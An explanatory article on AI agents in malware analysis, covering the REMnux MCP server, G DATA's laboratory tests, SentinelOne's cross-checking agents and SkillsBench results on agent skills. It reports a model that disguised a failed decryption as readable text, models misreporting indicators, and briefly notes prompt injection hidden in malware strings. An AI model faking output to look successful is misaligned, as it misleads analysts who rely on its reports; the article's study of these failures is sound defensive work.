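# AI agents for malware analysis and other security work: how they operate, how reliable they are, and what risks they bring

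## What malware analysts do, and what an AI agent takes over

Malware analysts examine suspicious programs to learn what they do, whether they are harmful and how to recognise them on other machines. Malware, short for malicious software, includes programs that steal passwords, encrypt a victim's files for ransom or give an intruder remote control of a computer. Analysts rarely have the source code, so they work out a program's behaviour from the compiled file. This is called reverse engineering, and it can take hours or days for a single sample.

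Since about 2025, security teams have handed parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads their output and chooses the next step. How much of the work an agent can take over depends on what each stage of an analysis can establish and whether anyone can check the result.

### One file, from arrival to report

Malware analysis typically starts with triage, a quick check to decide whether a file deserves more time. *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes a session in which an AI agent downloaded a 26.2-megabyte archive from attacker-controlled storage. The archive held one Windows program, cherome.exe, whose name imitates the Chrome browser's. The agent recorded the program's type, size and hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), then ran 16 analysis tools on it in about three minutes. Triage can match a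 file to a known sample and find grounds for suspicion, such as the misspelt name, but it reveals little about an unfamiliar program. Changing a single byte produces a new hash, so the lack of a match is weak evidence of anything.

The SANS Institute's *Malware Analysis Cheat Sheet* lists the stages of analysis in order, starting with an automated assessment and moving through the sample's static properties and behaviour to its code. In practice, analysts move back and forth because they often find something at one stage that they need to check at another.

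Static analysis means examining a file without running it. The analyst reads the file's headers, the text strings inside it and the list of operating-system functions it can call. In a fake browser installer, an unexplained web address would be a lead. Static analysis can reach code that runs only on a certain date or a certain victim's machine, which a test run might never trigger. But *What Malware Actually Does* (Andam, Grant and Kaabouch, 2026) points out that its findings are inferences, since code that could contact a server may never do so. The tools also make mistakes. *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, by the security company SentinelOne, describes a tool that turned a slash in a server address into an underscore. The false address would have gone into an AI-written report as fact if SentinelOne had not compared the tool's output with a second tool's.

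To follow the program's logic, the analyst uses a decompiler, which converts a compiled program back into approximate, readable source code. Compilation usually discards the programmer's variable names and comments, and a decompiler cannot recover them. It can also add redundant variables, swap one kind of loop for another or get a function's return value wrong, as a worked example in *FidelityGPT* (2025) shows. Outright errors are less common. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) cites an earlier test of Ghidra, a widely used decompiler, that flagged 4,515 wrongly decompiled functions among roughly 93,000.

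Language models are very good at making decompiled code pleasant to read, but Asjad's experiment shows that readable output isn't necessarily reliable. Asjad had a model clean up decompiled functions and give the variables sensible names, then repeated the test with the input scrambled so that a reader could no longer tell which variable was which. The gain in naming accuracy changed by only 0.001 on a similarity score. The names were better than chance in both runs, so the model was recovering something real, perhaps from the loops and arithmetic that the scrambling left intact. But it made no measurable use of how data flowed through the function, and the output looked equally polished in both runs, so an analyst reading it could not tell which names were based on evidence.

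Packing can defeat static tools altogether. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small piece of code, the stub, which restores the original when someone runs the file. Until then, much of what a static tool can extract is the unpacking routine, according to *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023). Legitimate developers also use packing to shrink downloads and protect proprietary code, so it isn't proof of bad intent. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) warns that automatic classifiers trained mostly on packed malware learn to treat packing itself as evidence of malware.

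Some malware does more than pack its code in a single layer. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes an information stealer that decrypts critical functions just before using them and encrypts them again shortly afterwards. In a copy of the computer's memory, any of these functions that were not in use at that moment are therefore unreadable.

Dynamic analysis means running the file in a controlled environment and recording what it does. The environment is usually a sandbox, a system isolated so that suspicious code can't reach other systems. Analysts can then observe which processes the program starts, which files it writes and which addresses it contacts, instead of inferring them. But a sandbox records only what happens during the run, and malware often checks for signs of a sandbox and stops if it finds them. Andam and colleagues ran 8,047 programs and recorded enough activity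 to use from only 2,516. None of the 200 samples from one malware family, Phorpiex, qualified, because they briefly checked their surroundings and quit within seconds. However, 489 of the 1,212 harmless programs also produced too little activity, so a lack of activity isn't always evasion. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) collects estimates of how much malware evades analysis, which range from 0.03% to 81% for different techniques and sets of samples.

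The analyst extracts indicators of compromise from these stages. These are traces, such as file hashes or web addresses, that show a system may have been attacked. Defenders can immediately search their networks for them, so a wrong indicator can waste time or lead them to block something harmless. In *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the antivirus company G DATA describes how a small model classified a document as clean but reported a "very suspicious" domain in it. The domain was the analysis tool's own website, which the tool prints at the top of its output. Malware authors also create confusion deliberately. XLoader, for example, hides its real control servers among dozens of decoys.

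The analyst then gives a final verdict on the file, usually malicious or benign, and writes a report. Zeltser's *A Report Template for Malware Analysis* covers the malware family with a level of confidence, the program's capabilities, the indicators and the evidence behind the main findings. It also has a section for what the analyst could not resolve, trigger or verify, and an optional appendix for scripts that let a colleague reproduce the findings.

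### The agent loop

*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) defines an agent as a language model set up to solve a task and equipped with the tools to do so. For example, an analyst might ask whether cherome.exe contacts an outside server. The model receives the question and descriptions of the available tools, then produces a structured request to extract the file's strings. The model can't run the tool itself, so ordinary software around it does this and adds the output to the text the model is working from. If the output includes a web address, the model might next request the decompiled function that uses it. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

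Zeltser's *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* describes how the agent and the analyst divide the work. The agent plans the approach, selects and runs tools, interprets their output and writes custom code when the standard tools aren't enough. The analyst frames the questions, judges what matters and checks the findings, treating the agent's conclusions as hypotheses.

SentinelOne estimates that examining a program at the function level in this loop takes 15 to 50 tool calls, each with a round trip to the model. If the model doesn't query a particular constant, it will also miss the decryption routine that depends on it. For unattended work on many files, SentinelOne therefore chose fixed scripts that extract everything in one sweep and leave the model to interpret the results. This helps with coverage, but a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Decompiled programs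 are long, and Radey and colleagues note that cutting them into pieces hides connections between the pieces.

### MCP servers and agent skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between AI agents and their tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Developers previously had to maintain a separate connector for each data source, a problem that Anthropic created the protocol to solve (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A server for a decompiler might offer one tool that lists a program's functions and another that decompiles a chosen function. The agent sends the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result. The protocol is now very widely used. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

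An agent with access to a decompiler also needs to know when to use it, and agent skills provide that guidance. A skill is a reusable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it is relevant to the task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

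Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by the instructions. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and other resources such as templates. The agent loads this material in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the body of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if the task requires them, and it can run a script without reading the script's text. An agent can therefore have many skills installed and still keep most of its working space free for the file it is examining.

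A skill is text the model reads, like a prompt, but it is stored on disk and used whenever a task matches it, whereas a user writes a prompt for the task at hand. A skill describes when to use tools, which carry out actions such as decompiling a function, and how to interpret the results. Adding a skill doesn't change the model's internal parameters, as training would, and deleting the skill's folder removes the expertise. G DATA's analyst recommends separate skills for particular kinds of sample, such as a JavaScript skill that lists the right tools, because the model otherwise uses up its budget finding them by trial and error.

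Prompt injection is text meant to change what an AI does or concludes, placed in material the AI reads. A malware author can hide such text among a program's ordinary strings, according to the documentation for REMnux, a Linux toolkit for malware analysis.

A tool or ability is dual-use if it serves attackers as well as defenders. An agent that recovers a program's hidden logic can help defenders detect malware, but it can also help attackers search legitimate software for weaknesses.

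### Scoring verdicts

Three measures recur in tests of malware detection. Suppose a system judges 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. These counts are invented.

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious files | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign files | 20 | 880 | 900 |

A system that scans 100 malicious files and 900 benign ones might flag 60 of the malicious files and 20 of the benign ones. Its precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, is 60 of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of malicious files that it flags, is 60 of 100, or 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of benign files that it flags, is 20 of 900, or about 2.2%. A system can achieve high precision but low recall by flagging only the most obvious cases.

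Precision also depends heavily on the mix of files in the test. Andam and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on their sandbox recordings, and in testing it flagged 264 of 269 malicious files and 16 of 109 benign ones. Its precision was 94% despite a false positive rate of nearly 15%, but only because malicious files outnumbered benign ones by more than two to one. If one file in a hundred were malicious and the classifier's error rates held, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

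### Why an unpacking script is easier to trust than a verdict

All these figures depend on knowing the correct answers, which are uncertain for malware. Labels based on agreement among antivirus products include those products' errors. Andam and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling files by source, but acknowledged that their classifier might have partly learned to tell the sources apart.

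The code alone may not show whether a program is malicious. A remote-control program can be the same file whether a company's support staff installed it or an intruder did, and both malware and commercial software use protection against reverse engineering. An analyst can run a suspicious program and watch what it does, but the run doesn't produce a verdict. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes this problem as the lack of a computable validator. Checking a verdict therefore takes another expert's judgement, although the agent was supposed to reduce the need for scarce experts.

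An analyst can check an unpacking script by running it on the sample and seeing whether the hidden program comes out. A G DATA analyst with 11 years in the field had disliked language models but changed their mind after seeing such scripts work. A beginner had asked an online group for help with a packed sample, and the analyst took half an hour to reach its second stage. Seconds later, a less experienced member posted an AI-written script that unpacked every stage. In the analyst's later trials, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each took 30 minutes to write a working decryption script for a sample that had taken the analyst about six hours by hand.

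At the same laboratory, the models did poorly on reports and verdicts, which, unlike scripts, cannot be tested by running them. Reports still had frequent mistakes in key points after the model had checked them five times, and the analyst called the verdicts "the worst". When the models could see other scanners' results, they relied on them, which is little help to a team that handles the files those scanners got wrong. This is one person's experience with models that have since been replaced, so the error rates may well have fallen, but even with better models, analysts could not test a verdict by running it.

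Running a script is still only a partial check. A script could print an invented server address instead of extracting one, so G DATA's analyst recommends a brief look at the code first. Bukhteyev had a similar problem with XLoader. A decryption routine produced garbage because it had the wrong key, and the model re-encoded the output to look like the printable text it was supposed to find. Bukhteyev banned such changes and had the model test its work against data captured from the running program. The resulting unpacker took about 40 minutes and 39 MCP calls. It worked on that sample but failed on samples from other versions of XLoader until a human adjusted it.

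## The REMnux laboratory: an agent working under an analyst

REMnux is a free Linux toolkit with more than 200 tools for analysing malicious software. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches malware analysis at the SANS Institute, created the first version in 2010, when, according to *REMnux v8*, he needed a way to package the tools for teaching. Version 8, released in early 2026, added the REMnux MCP server, which connects an AI agent to all of these tools.

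Zeltser designed the server for an agent that works under a human analyst. He has published walkthroughs of real sessions, which let readers trace what the agent based its conclusions on. G DATA's analyst separately tested agents in a home-built laboratory, using samples with known answers to show how often such conclusions are wrong.

### Four roles

*Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux* assigns roles to the analyst, the agent, the server and the REMnux system. The analyst directs and checks the work, and the agent carries it out. The server provides the agent with access to the tools and guidance on which to use and how to read the results. The tools run on REMnux, a disposable virtual machine or container (a self-contained system that the analyst can delete and recreate). This setup also limits the damage if a hostile file manipulates the agent.

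The server recommends tools, the agent decides on the workflow, and the analyst can redirect the agent at any point. In Help Net Security's *REMnux v8 brings AI integration to the Linux malware analysis toolkit*, Zeltser says the hardest design challenge was giving the agent enough guidance while leaving it free to think creatively. An agent with this freedom can miss things, which is why SentinelOne chose fixed scripts. Zeltser's design instead assumes that an analyst is following the investigation and can ask for whatever the agent skipped.

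The sample stays on REMnux, but the agent has to send any text the tools extract from it to the company that runs the model. Malware samples sometimes contain information about their victims, so Zeltser advises analysts to choose a provider whose data handling they trust.

### Choosing tools and shortening their output

An agent with an ordinary command line could run any tool on REMnux, but it would first have to work out which of the 200 suited the file. When the agent asks the server for an analysis, however, the server detects the file's type and runs the matching tools in sequence. For an Office document, it runs tools that look for macros, small programs embedded in the document. For a PDF, it runs tools that take apart the file's internal objects. Before running the tools, it deals with some common obstacles, such as encryption on an Office document.

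The agent can choose among three depths of analysis. According to REMnux, the quick level draws on about 15 tools, the standard level on about 60 and the deep level on about 78, and the file's type determines which of them run. In Zeltser's two published sessions, a standard analysis of a Windows program used 16 tools. The agent can also request a list of suitable tools without running any, so the analyst can review the plan.

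Some of the built-in knowledge is mundane. When a program finishes, it returns a number to the system, and anything other than zero usually means it failed. But several malware tools return a nonzero number when they find something. A general-purpose connector would report those findings as errors, so the server interprets the number separately for each tool.

Sixteen tools can produce more text than a model can use. Once their combined output passes about 32 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text, the server instead returns a summary with the main findings from each tool and all the indicators of compromise. It saves the full output to files that the agent can search later.

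A summary can mislead an agent if it doesn't distinguish between finding nothing and not looking. The server can interpret the output of only some tools, and it used to label the others "clean", which an agent could easily have taken as a negative result. It now labels them "not assessed" and has separate labels for tools that failed or ran out of time. A "clean" label still means only that the server found nothing to report in that tool's output, and REMnux warns that a benign verdict needs other evidence.

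The server also leaves hashes out of the list of indicators it compiles. Nearly all the hashes in the output of analysis tools are ones the tools computed themselves, for example of one section of a file. An agent that collected them would wrongly report them as evidence about the malware.

### Countering the assumption of malice

AI agents without specialist guidance tend to treat everything in a suspicious file as suspicious. In the abstract of a talk at the Blue Team Con security conference, Zeltser (2026) describes agents that label every call to the operating system as suspicious and every string as an indicator of compromise. Zeltser's usual example is GetProcAddress, a Windows function that lets a running program look up other functions. Malware uses it to hide what it does, but almost every legitimate Windows program uses it too.

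Analysis tools make this worse because they are designed for people who already know which warnings to ignore. If a tool labels a routine function "suspicious", an agent tends to treat the label as a conclusion. The server therefore replaces "suspicious" with "notable" in its summaries and adds notes that prompt the agent to consider harmless explanations and state how confident it is. The detection rules stay the same.

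The precaution also applies to file names. Analysts often name a sample after the malware family they suspect, and an attacker can give a file any name. Under the server's instructions, the agent should treat a family name in a file name as a lead to check, never as a basis for identifying the malware.

Zeltser has not published a comparison of runs with and without the neutral wording, but two 2026 studies of related security tasks suggest that the concern behind it is justified. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how slanted surrounding text affects language models' search for vulnerabilities in source code. Of the three biases studied, framing had the strongest and most consistent effect. Compared with neutral wording, the models missed more vulnerabilities when the text emphasised gains and found more when it emphasised violations. Suggested verdicts came second, and an explicit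 assurance that the code was safe swayed most of the models more than a softer hint did. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok score strategies for defending a computer network. When the researchers relabelled a poor strategy "optimal defender", it often scored as well as or better than the truly optimal one.

These results also suggest a risk in Zeltser's approach. If wording can push a model towards finding harm, it can also push the model away from it, so repeated reminders about innocent explanations might lead an agent to excuse real malware. Zeltser's demonstrations can't settle this because they include no comparison run to show what the reminders changed. They also use only malicious samples, so they don't show how often the agent would mistake a harmless program for malware.

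The server's second safeguard depends less on tone. One of its main tools, capa, compares a program's features with a set of rules and lists what the program may be able to do. Some rules match instructions or calls to the operating system, and others match only text stored in the file. The server separates the two groups so that an agent can tell whether a program contains code that could do something or only words associated with it. The server can also check whether any code refers to a particular string. Neither check can establish that the code ever runs.

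### The AutoIt session

Zeltser's *Analyzing an Obfuscated AutoIt Info-Stealer* describes how an agent analyzed a 4.2-megabyte Windows program called ACWEBaQ.exe. An info-stealer is malware that collects data such as passwords and card numbers. AutoIt is a scripting language for automating Windows tasks that malware authors also use. The agent worked largely on its own and made more than 30 tool calls.

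A standard analysis took 51 seconds and found two layers of packaging. The outer layer was a self-extracting archive made with IExpress, a packaging program that comes with Windows. The inner layer was compiled with AutoIt.

The agent opened the archive and found nine files with arbitrary names, such as Dad and Foo. One was a batch script, a text file of Windows commands, whose author had replaced individual letters with invented names to make the commands unreadable. The agent resolved more than 50 of these substitutions. It worked out that the script assembled a program from four other files and then started it with encrypted configuration data.

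The agent then wrote a short Python program that repeated the assembly without running the result. This produced a 1.1-megabyte Windows program, which on a victim's computer would normally exist on disk only briefly. A deep analysis of the new file took 427 seconds and found matches for 22 YARA rules. YARA searches files for patterns, such as strings or sequences of bytes, that its users associate with malware or with a type of behaviour.

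Zeltser puts the analysis time at about eight minutes. The two scans alone took 478 seconds, two seconds short of eight minutes, so the figure seems to leave out most of the time the model spent reading and writing between tool calls. The whole session probably took longer, although still far less time than a person would need.

The agent's account of the packaging is well supported. It read the script, and rebuilding the program tested whether it had understood it. If the agent had joined the wrong files or put them in the wrong order, the result would probably not have been a well-formed Windows program that other tools could analyse.

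Its account of what the program does is much weaker. The walkthrough lists nine capabilities, including keylogging (recording what the victim types), taking screenshots and injecting code into other programs. Eight are based on a YARA match, and the ninth, parsing credit card numbers, on a capa match. None is supported by both tools, although Zeltser describes them as independently pointing to an info-stealer.

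There is also reason to expect false matches in this kind of file. A compiled AutoIt program contains the AutoIt interpreter, which provides functions such as reading the Windows registry, downloading files and handling keystrokes to any script that needs them. A general rule that looks for such functions could match a harmless AutoIt program. Extracting and reading this program's script would show which of the functions it used. REMnux includes a tool for this, AutoIt-Ripper, but the walkthrough does not mention a recovered script. It also does not give the address of any server that the program contacts, although HTTP communication is one of the nine capabilities. The only indicators in the walkthrough are the hashes of the two programs.

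The verdict of malicious is probably still right, because it's hard to think of an honest reason to cut a program into pieces and scramble the instructions for reassembling it. But an agent can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Malaika* (2026) criticises existing tests of malware-detection agents because most of them check only the label, not whether the agent correctly reconstructed the malicious behaviour. A defender deciding whether to cancel a company's payment cards needs to know what the program did. Zeltser also notes that labels from YARA and capa are "indicative rather than definitive".

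Pattern matching did produce errors in Zeltser's other session, with the fake Chrome installer. The first scan wrongly identified the file as an AutoIt program and as the product of UPX, a common packer. The agent first saw signs of the mistake when the extraction tools for AutoIt and UPX failed. The file was made with Gentee, a framework for building installers, and none of the standard tools could open its archive format. The agent looked up the format's documentation online, wrote a program to read the archive's table of contents and recovered the names, sizes and checksums of three files.

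The agent never managed to extract the files, but *Analyzing a Trojanized Chrome Installer* describes one as a legitimate Chrome installer used as a decoy and another as a tool that gives the attacker a hidden channel through the network company Cloudflare. Both descriptions are plausible, but they rest largely on the names ChromeSetup.exe and cloudflared_installer.exe. The attacker chose those names and could have made them misleading, since the outer file was already pretending to be Chrome.

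### G DATA's test on known samples

Neither walkthrough checks the agent's findings against an independent analysis. G DATA's analyst could, because the March 2026 test used samples that the analyst had already analyzed by hand. The analyst had also written reports on several of them.

The laboratory ran on a laptop about 12 years old and took a weekend to build. It had two virtual machines. One ran REMnux, with the agent and the tools for static analysis. The other ran Windows 10 and was for executing malware, so its only connection was an internal link to the first. Through MCP servers, the agent could use a command line on the Windows machine and a debugger, which pauses a running program so that it can be inspected. The analyst later added the Ghidra decompiler. Before that, the agent read the program's individual machine instructions, which led to the same results but cost far more.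 With usage-based pricing, one analysis could cost between 5 and 20 euros.

The analyst began with three models: OpenAI's GPT 5.1, its cheaper version GPT 5.1-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first sample was an Office document that exploited a flaw in Equation Editor, an old Office component for writing formulas. GPT 5.1-mini classified the document as clean because it contained no macros, which this attack doesn't need. The same model had reported an analysis tool's own website as a very suspicious domain. The larger GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake, so using a more capable model did not prevent it.

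GPT 5.1 identified the document as unusual but found nothing malicious in it. After the analyst told it to look for an Equation Editor attack, it found the hidden code, emulated it (ran it in a simulated computer) and recovered the web address from which the document fetches the next stage of the malware. Sonnet 4.6 identified the probable attack without help and gave the correct verdict, but it did not find the address. It searched the extracted files for text that looked like a web address, but the hidden code assembles the address only when it runs. The analyst suggested emulation, which worked immediately.

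Both models therefore reached the answer with help from an analyst who already knew it. The analyst acknowledges that they knew to ask Sonnet about the next stage only because they had analysed the sample before. A less suspicious analyst working on an unfamiliar document might have accepted GPT 5.1's first answer.

The two larger models did best on the harder sample, which had encrypted files. Each wrote a decryption script in 30 minutes, while the analyst took six hours. This comparison slightly overstates the models' advantage, because the analyst's script also worked on similar samples and theirs worked only on this one. The analyst allowed another hour to check a model's script and make it general, which would bring the total to an hour and a half, a quarter of the analyst's time.

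The agent did much worse at writing reports. The analyst wrote a skill that required it to list every step a reader would need to verify its findings, then added verification passes in which the model rechecked details such as addresses, hashes, file names and registry keys against the sample. After five passes, the reports still had mistakes, including wrong indicators of compromise, wrong relationships between files and wrong persistence locations (the places where malware installs itself so that it starts again after a reboot). The analyst doesn't explain why the passes failed. One likely reason is that a model checking its own work with the same tools will often misread the same output in the same way.

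The analyst concluded that neither the models' reports nor their verdicts could be trusted. The models frequently misjudged the importance of findings and drew conclusions from too little evidence. They also relied on results from VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus products. When the analyst prohibited the use of these results for verdicts, the models stopped relying on them but still gave wrong verdicts.

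Speed did help with more than writing scripts. One sample was an application of about ten thousand files, which the analyst had studied in detail a year earlier. An agent found a leftover path in one configuration file that included the name of the developer's project. Such a clue can help link a program to its author, and the analyst was unlikely to find it by hand. Anyone can easily verify it by opening the file.

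This single tester didn't report how many samples or errors there were, so "frequently" can't be turned into a rate. G DATA's *LLMs in Security Research* (September 2026) acknowledged substantial progress in recent months but said analysts must still verify any model's output before publishing it.

### Dividing the work

Zeltser (2026) came to a similar position that month in *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, which describes two ways to divide an investigation between an analyst and an agent. In agent-led work, the agent plans the steps, runs the tools and interprets the output. In analyst-led work, the analyst makes the plan, and both run the tools and interpret the output. In both cases, the analyst verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions.

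Much of the work Zeltser suggests delegating to an agent produces something the analyst can test, such as a script that decodes hidden strings or repeats a procedure the analyst has already carried out by hand. The agent can also search long activity logs and explain decompiled code. Zeltser suggests having it write only the first draft of a report, so the disagreement with G DATA's analyst is smaller than it looks, and does not list final verdicts among the tasks to delegate.

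Zeltser also recommends asking narrow questions such as "What does this function do?", because the analyst can compare the answer with the function. The analyst can't easily check the answer to a broad question like "Is this file malicious?" In a long session, an early mistake stays in the text the model is working from and can influence everything after it, so Zeltser suggests starting a new session with only the findings that the analyst wants the agent to consider. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the agent should drop it and recheck any conclusion that relied on it.

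Other tips cover isolating the laboratory and what to do when a provider's safeguards stop the agent. The most detailed advice concerns verification, and most of it corresponds to errors that analysts have already seen:

| Observed error | Zeltser's advice | Would it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Two models reported a tool's own website as a suspicious domain (G DATA) | Check that each indicator came from the sample and not from a tool's banner or help text | Yes |
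| A search for the next stage's web address found nothing (G DATA) | Confirm important claims with another method | Yes; emulation revealed the address |
| Wrong indicators survived five verification passes (G DATA) | Make the agent cite the tool output behind each finding, then look for that output in the log | Only if the model invented or miscopied the indicator; a tool's own error would be in the log too |
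| A tool altered a character in a server address (SentinelOne) | Confirm important claims with another method | Yes, if the second tool reads the address correctly |
| A tool failed, and the agent drew nonsensical findings from its empty output (SentinelOne) | Check for tools that failed or timed out | Yes |
| Verdicts relied on other scanners (G DATA) | Hide earlier reports, and check which findings the agent derived from the sample | It would expose the borrowing but not correct the agent's own judgement |
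| A list of capabilities rested on pattern matches (Zeltser) | Ask whether the evidence is a string, code capable of the behaviour, or the sample observed doing it | It would show which claims need more work |

The last question in the table would also help with G DATA's wrong persistence locations. If the agent says a program installs itself in a certain folder, the analyst can run the program in the Windows machine and check whether a file appears there. The analyst can often test a claimed relationship between two files just as easily, by unpacking one and comparing the result with the other.

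Wrong verdicts are harder to catch. Zeltser advises analysts to describe the sample in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt whatever verdict the wording implies, and to challenge an agent that treats packing or protection against debugging as proof that the sample is malicious. Both tips guard against too much suspicion. But GPT 5.1-mini made the opposite mistake with the Equation Editor document, and a neutral description would not have helped. The analyst would have had to know that macros are only one of the things that can make a document dangerous, and to ask about the others.

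All this checking reduces the time an agent saves. SentinelOne tried to automate some of it with four agents, each using a different reverse engineering tool, that examine the same program one after another. Each agent must explicitly accept or reject the claims of those before it, and a second round reviews whatever is left. In one test, an agent claimed that the malware could obey a "download" command. The other agents rejected the claim because the word was an error introduced by one tool's decompiler. In another test, the review stopped the system from reporting ordinary text from the Go programming language as the address of a hidden server.

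This follows Zeltser's advice about a second method, except that agents do the work instead of a person. It probably works better than G DATA's repeated passes because the tools make different mistakes. It can't help when all the tools miss the same thing, or when their results agree but the model misinterprets them. SentinelOne has published examples of errors the system caught, but not how many it missed.

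### Who can do the checking

Zeltser says that agents give entry-level analysts access to techniques they might not otherwise have. But the advice on verification begins with learning the essentials of malware analysis, including assembly, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. G DATA's analyst likewise found that it took an experienced person to notice a misjudgement and redirect the model. Entry-level analysts, who would gain the most from an agent's help, are therefore the least able to tell when it is wrong.

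This matters less for scripts that unpack malware, because even a beginner can test them by running them. A beginner can't test a written report that way, and a polished report with several wrong indicators looks much like a correct one.

A report is harder to check outside the laboratory that produced it. In the September article, G DATA describes receiving a file that its products had not flagged and a link to a published report that called it malware. G DATA's analysts examined the file and found it clean. They could not tell whether the report was wrong or described a different file, because it omitted the sample's hash. The report also listed the identifiers of several browser extensions, but by then those identifiers led to newer versions with different contents.

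The wording made G DATA suspect that an AI had written the report, but it couldn't prove this. It argued that authorship didn't matter, since a person could just as easily have left out the hash. It asked other researchers to include the hashes of the files they examined in every report, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

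## Do written procedures make agents better at security work?

An experienced analyst can write down some of what they know as an agent skill for a less experienced colleague's agent to use. G DATA's analyst wrote skills for a private laboratory, and analysts can also download skills written by strangers. Installing a skill takes seconds, but its text takes up part of the model's context window, and bad advice may mislead the agent. Researchers have tested whether skills help by giving agents the same tasks with and without them, both in general office and technical work and in a few kinds of security work.

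### What a malware-analysis skill contains

*Malware Analyst* (tomabai, 2026) is a skill for Anthropic's Claude Code agent that appeared on the security company Tenable's exchange in June 2026. It has the agent analyze a suspicious file in six phases. The agent first identifies the file's type and any obvious obfuscation (deliberate scrambling of the code). It then removes the obfuscation layer by layer, explains in plain English what the code does, and extracts indicators of compromise, each with a confidence level. Finally, it writes detection rules and a short summary with immediate containment steps. The rules should describe the malware's technique instead of the names and text in one sample, so that they also catch variants.

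The skill forbids the agent from running the sample, even in a sandbox. If the code contains the key to an encrypted layer, the agent writes a separate program that only decrypts that layer. This is safe, but the agent never sees whether the malware behaves as its code suggests. Read strictly, the ban also covers emulation, which the agents in G DATA's laboratory used to find the web address in the Equation Editor document.

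The agent must also work out the actual value of every indicator before reporting it. This keeps scrambled placeholders out of the report, but it could lead a model to report a value it hasn't found. Bukhteyev's model did something similar with XLoader when it made a failed decryption look like readable text.

Other authors give different advice about running malware. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit *malware-analysis-methodology* (2026), the skill of that name has users run samples with tracing tools or inside containers. Socket's audit *malware-analyst* (2026) describes a third skill that combines static and dynamic steps with report templates. Socket warns that users could leak sensitive data by uploading files to outside services.

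An analyst choosing between these skills has little evidence of how well they work. Tenable's listing includes no test results, and the audits check for security risks but not whether a skill improves an analysis. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) notes that people often choose skills by popularity, ranking or the developer's reputation, although some public skills are malicious.

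### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how skills affect agents' performance on 87 tasks, from editing spreadsheets to analysing earthquake data. It tested 18 combinations of a model and agent software, the program that connects the model to its tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, making 9,396 runs in all. A fixed script checked whether each attempt passed. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to notice and open the relevant ones itself.

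With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The six that did best without skills gained about 13 points on average, while the other twelve gained about 18. This is weak evidence that stronger models need skills less, but the weakest combination gained the least.

A skill can help by telling agents which method to use. In one task, agents had to use river-flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. The models could already do the required calculation, but without a skill they didn't know which one the task called for. They improvised their own statistics and passed in 1.9% of attempts. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to apply it, they passed in 68.5%.

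The average gain is probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also took their skills from the top quarter by quality, which scored 10.1 out of 12 on average, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They acknowledge that this is an optimistic scenario.

### The security tasks

Seven of the 87 tasks were about cybersecurity, and their pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. One involved detecting an intrusion, and another auditing a program's dependencies (the outside software it relies on). Two involved repairing known vulnerabilities, and two involved fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find bugs. The last involved Suricata, a tool that monitors network traffic, and detecting stolen data leaving a network. None involved reverse engineering malware.

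Two tasks account for the whole gain. With skills, the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5% for intrusion detection and from 1.9% to 61.1% for the dependency audit. These increases add up to more than the total for all seven tasks, so the average pass rate for the other five must have fallen slightly, from about 41% to 39%. Li and colleagues report declines of 7.4 points for the Suricata task and 3.7 points for one of the repairs.

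The intrusion-detection skill specified which data source to use and warned about a quirk in reading it. Agents are unlikely to guess such details, and getting them wrong can invalidate every later step. In the two tasks where performance declined, agents following the skill were stuck with a method they couldn't debug when it failed. Seven tasks are too few to show how much skills help with security work in general, and Li and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from them. But the results do suggest that "security skills help by 19 points" is a poor summary, because two skills helped enormously and the others did almost nothing or some harm.

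Li and colleagues also found that tasks with short or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the longest skills gained only 0.7. They recommend concise skills, but only five tasks had very long skills, and those tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers did not test long and short versions of a skill on the same task.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

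If a model could write its own skills, nobody would need an expert to do it. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the 18 combinations. An agent first studied the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill. All three combinations did worse than with no skill at all:

| Model and agent software | No skill | Skill written by the agent | Skill selected by people |
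|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

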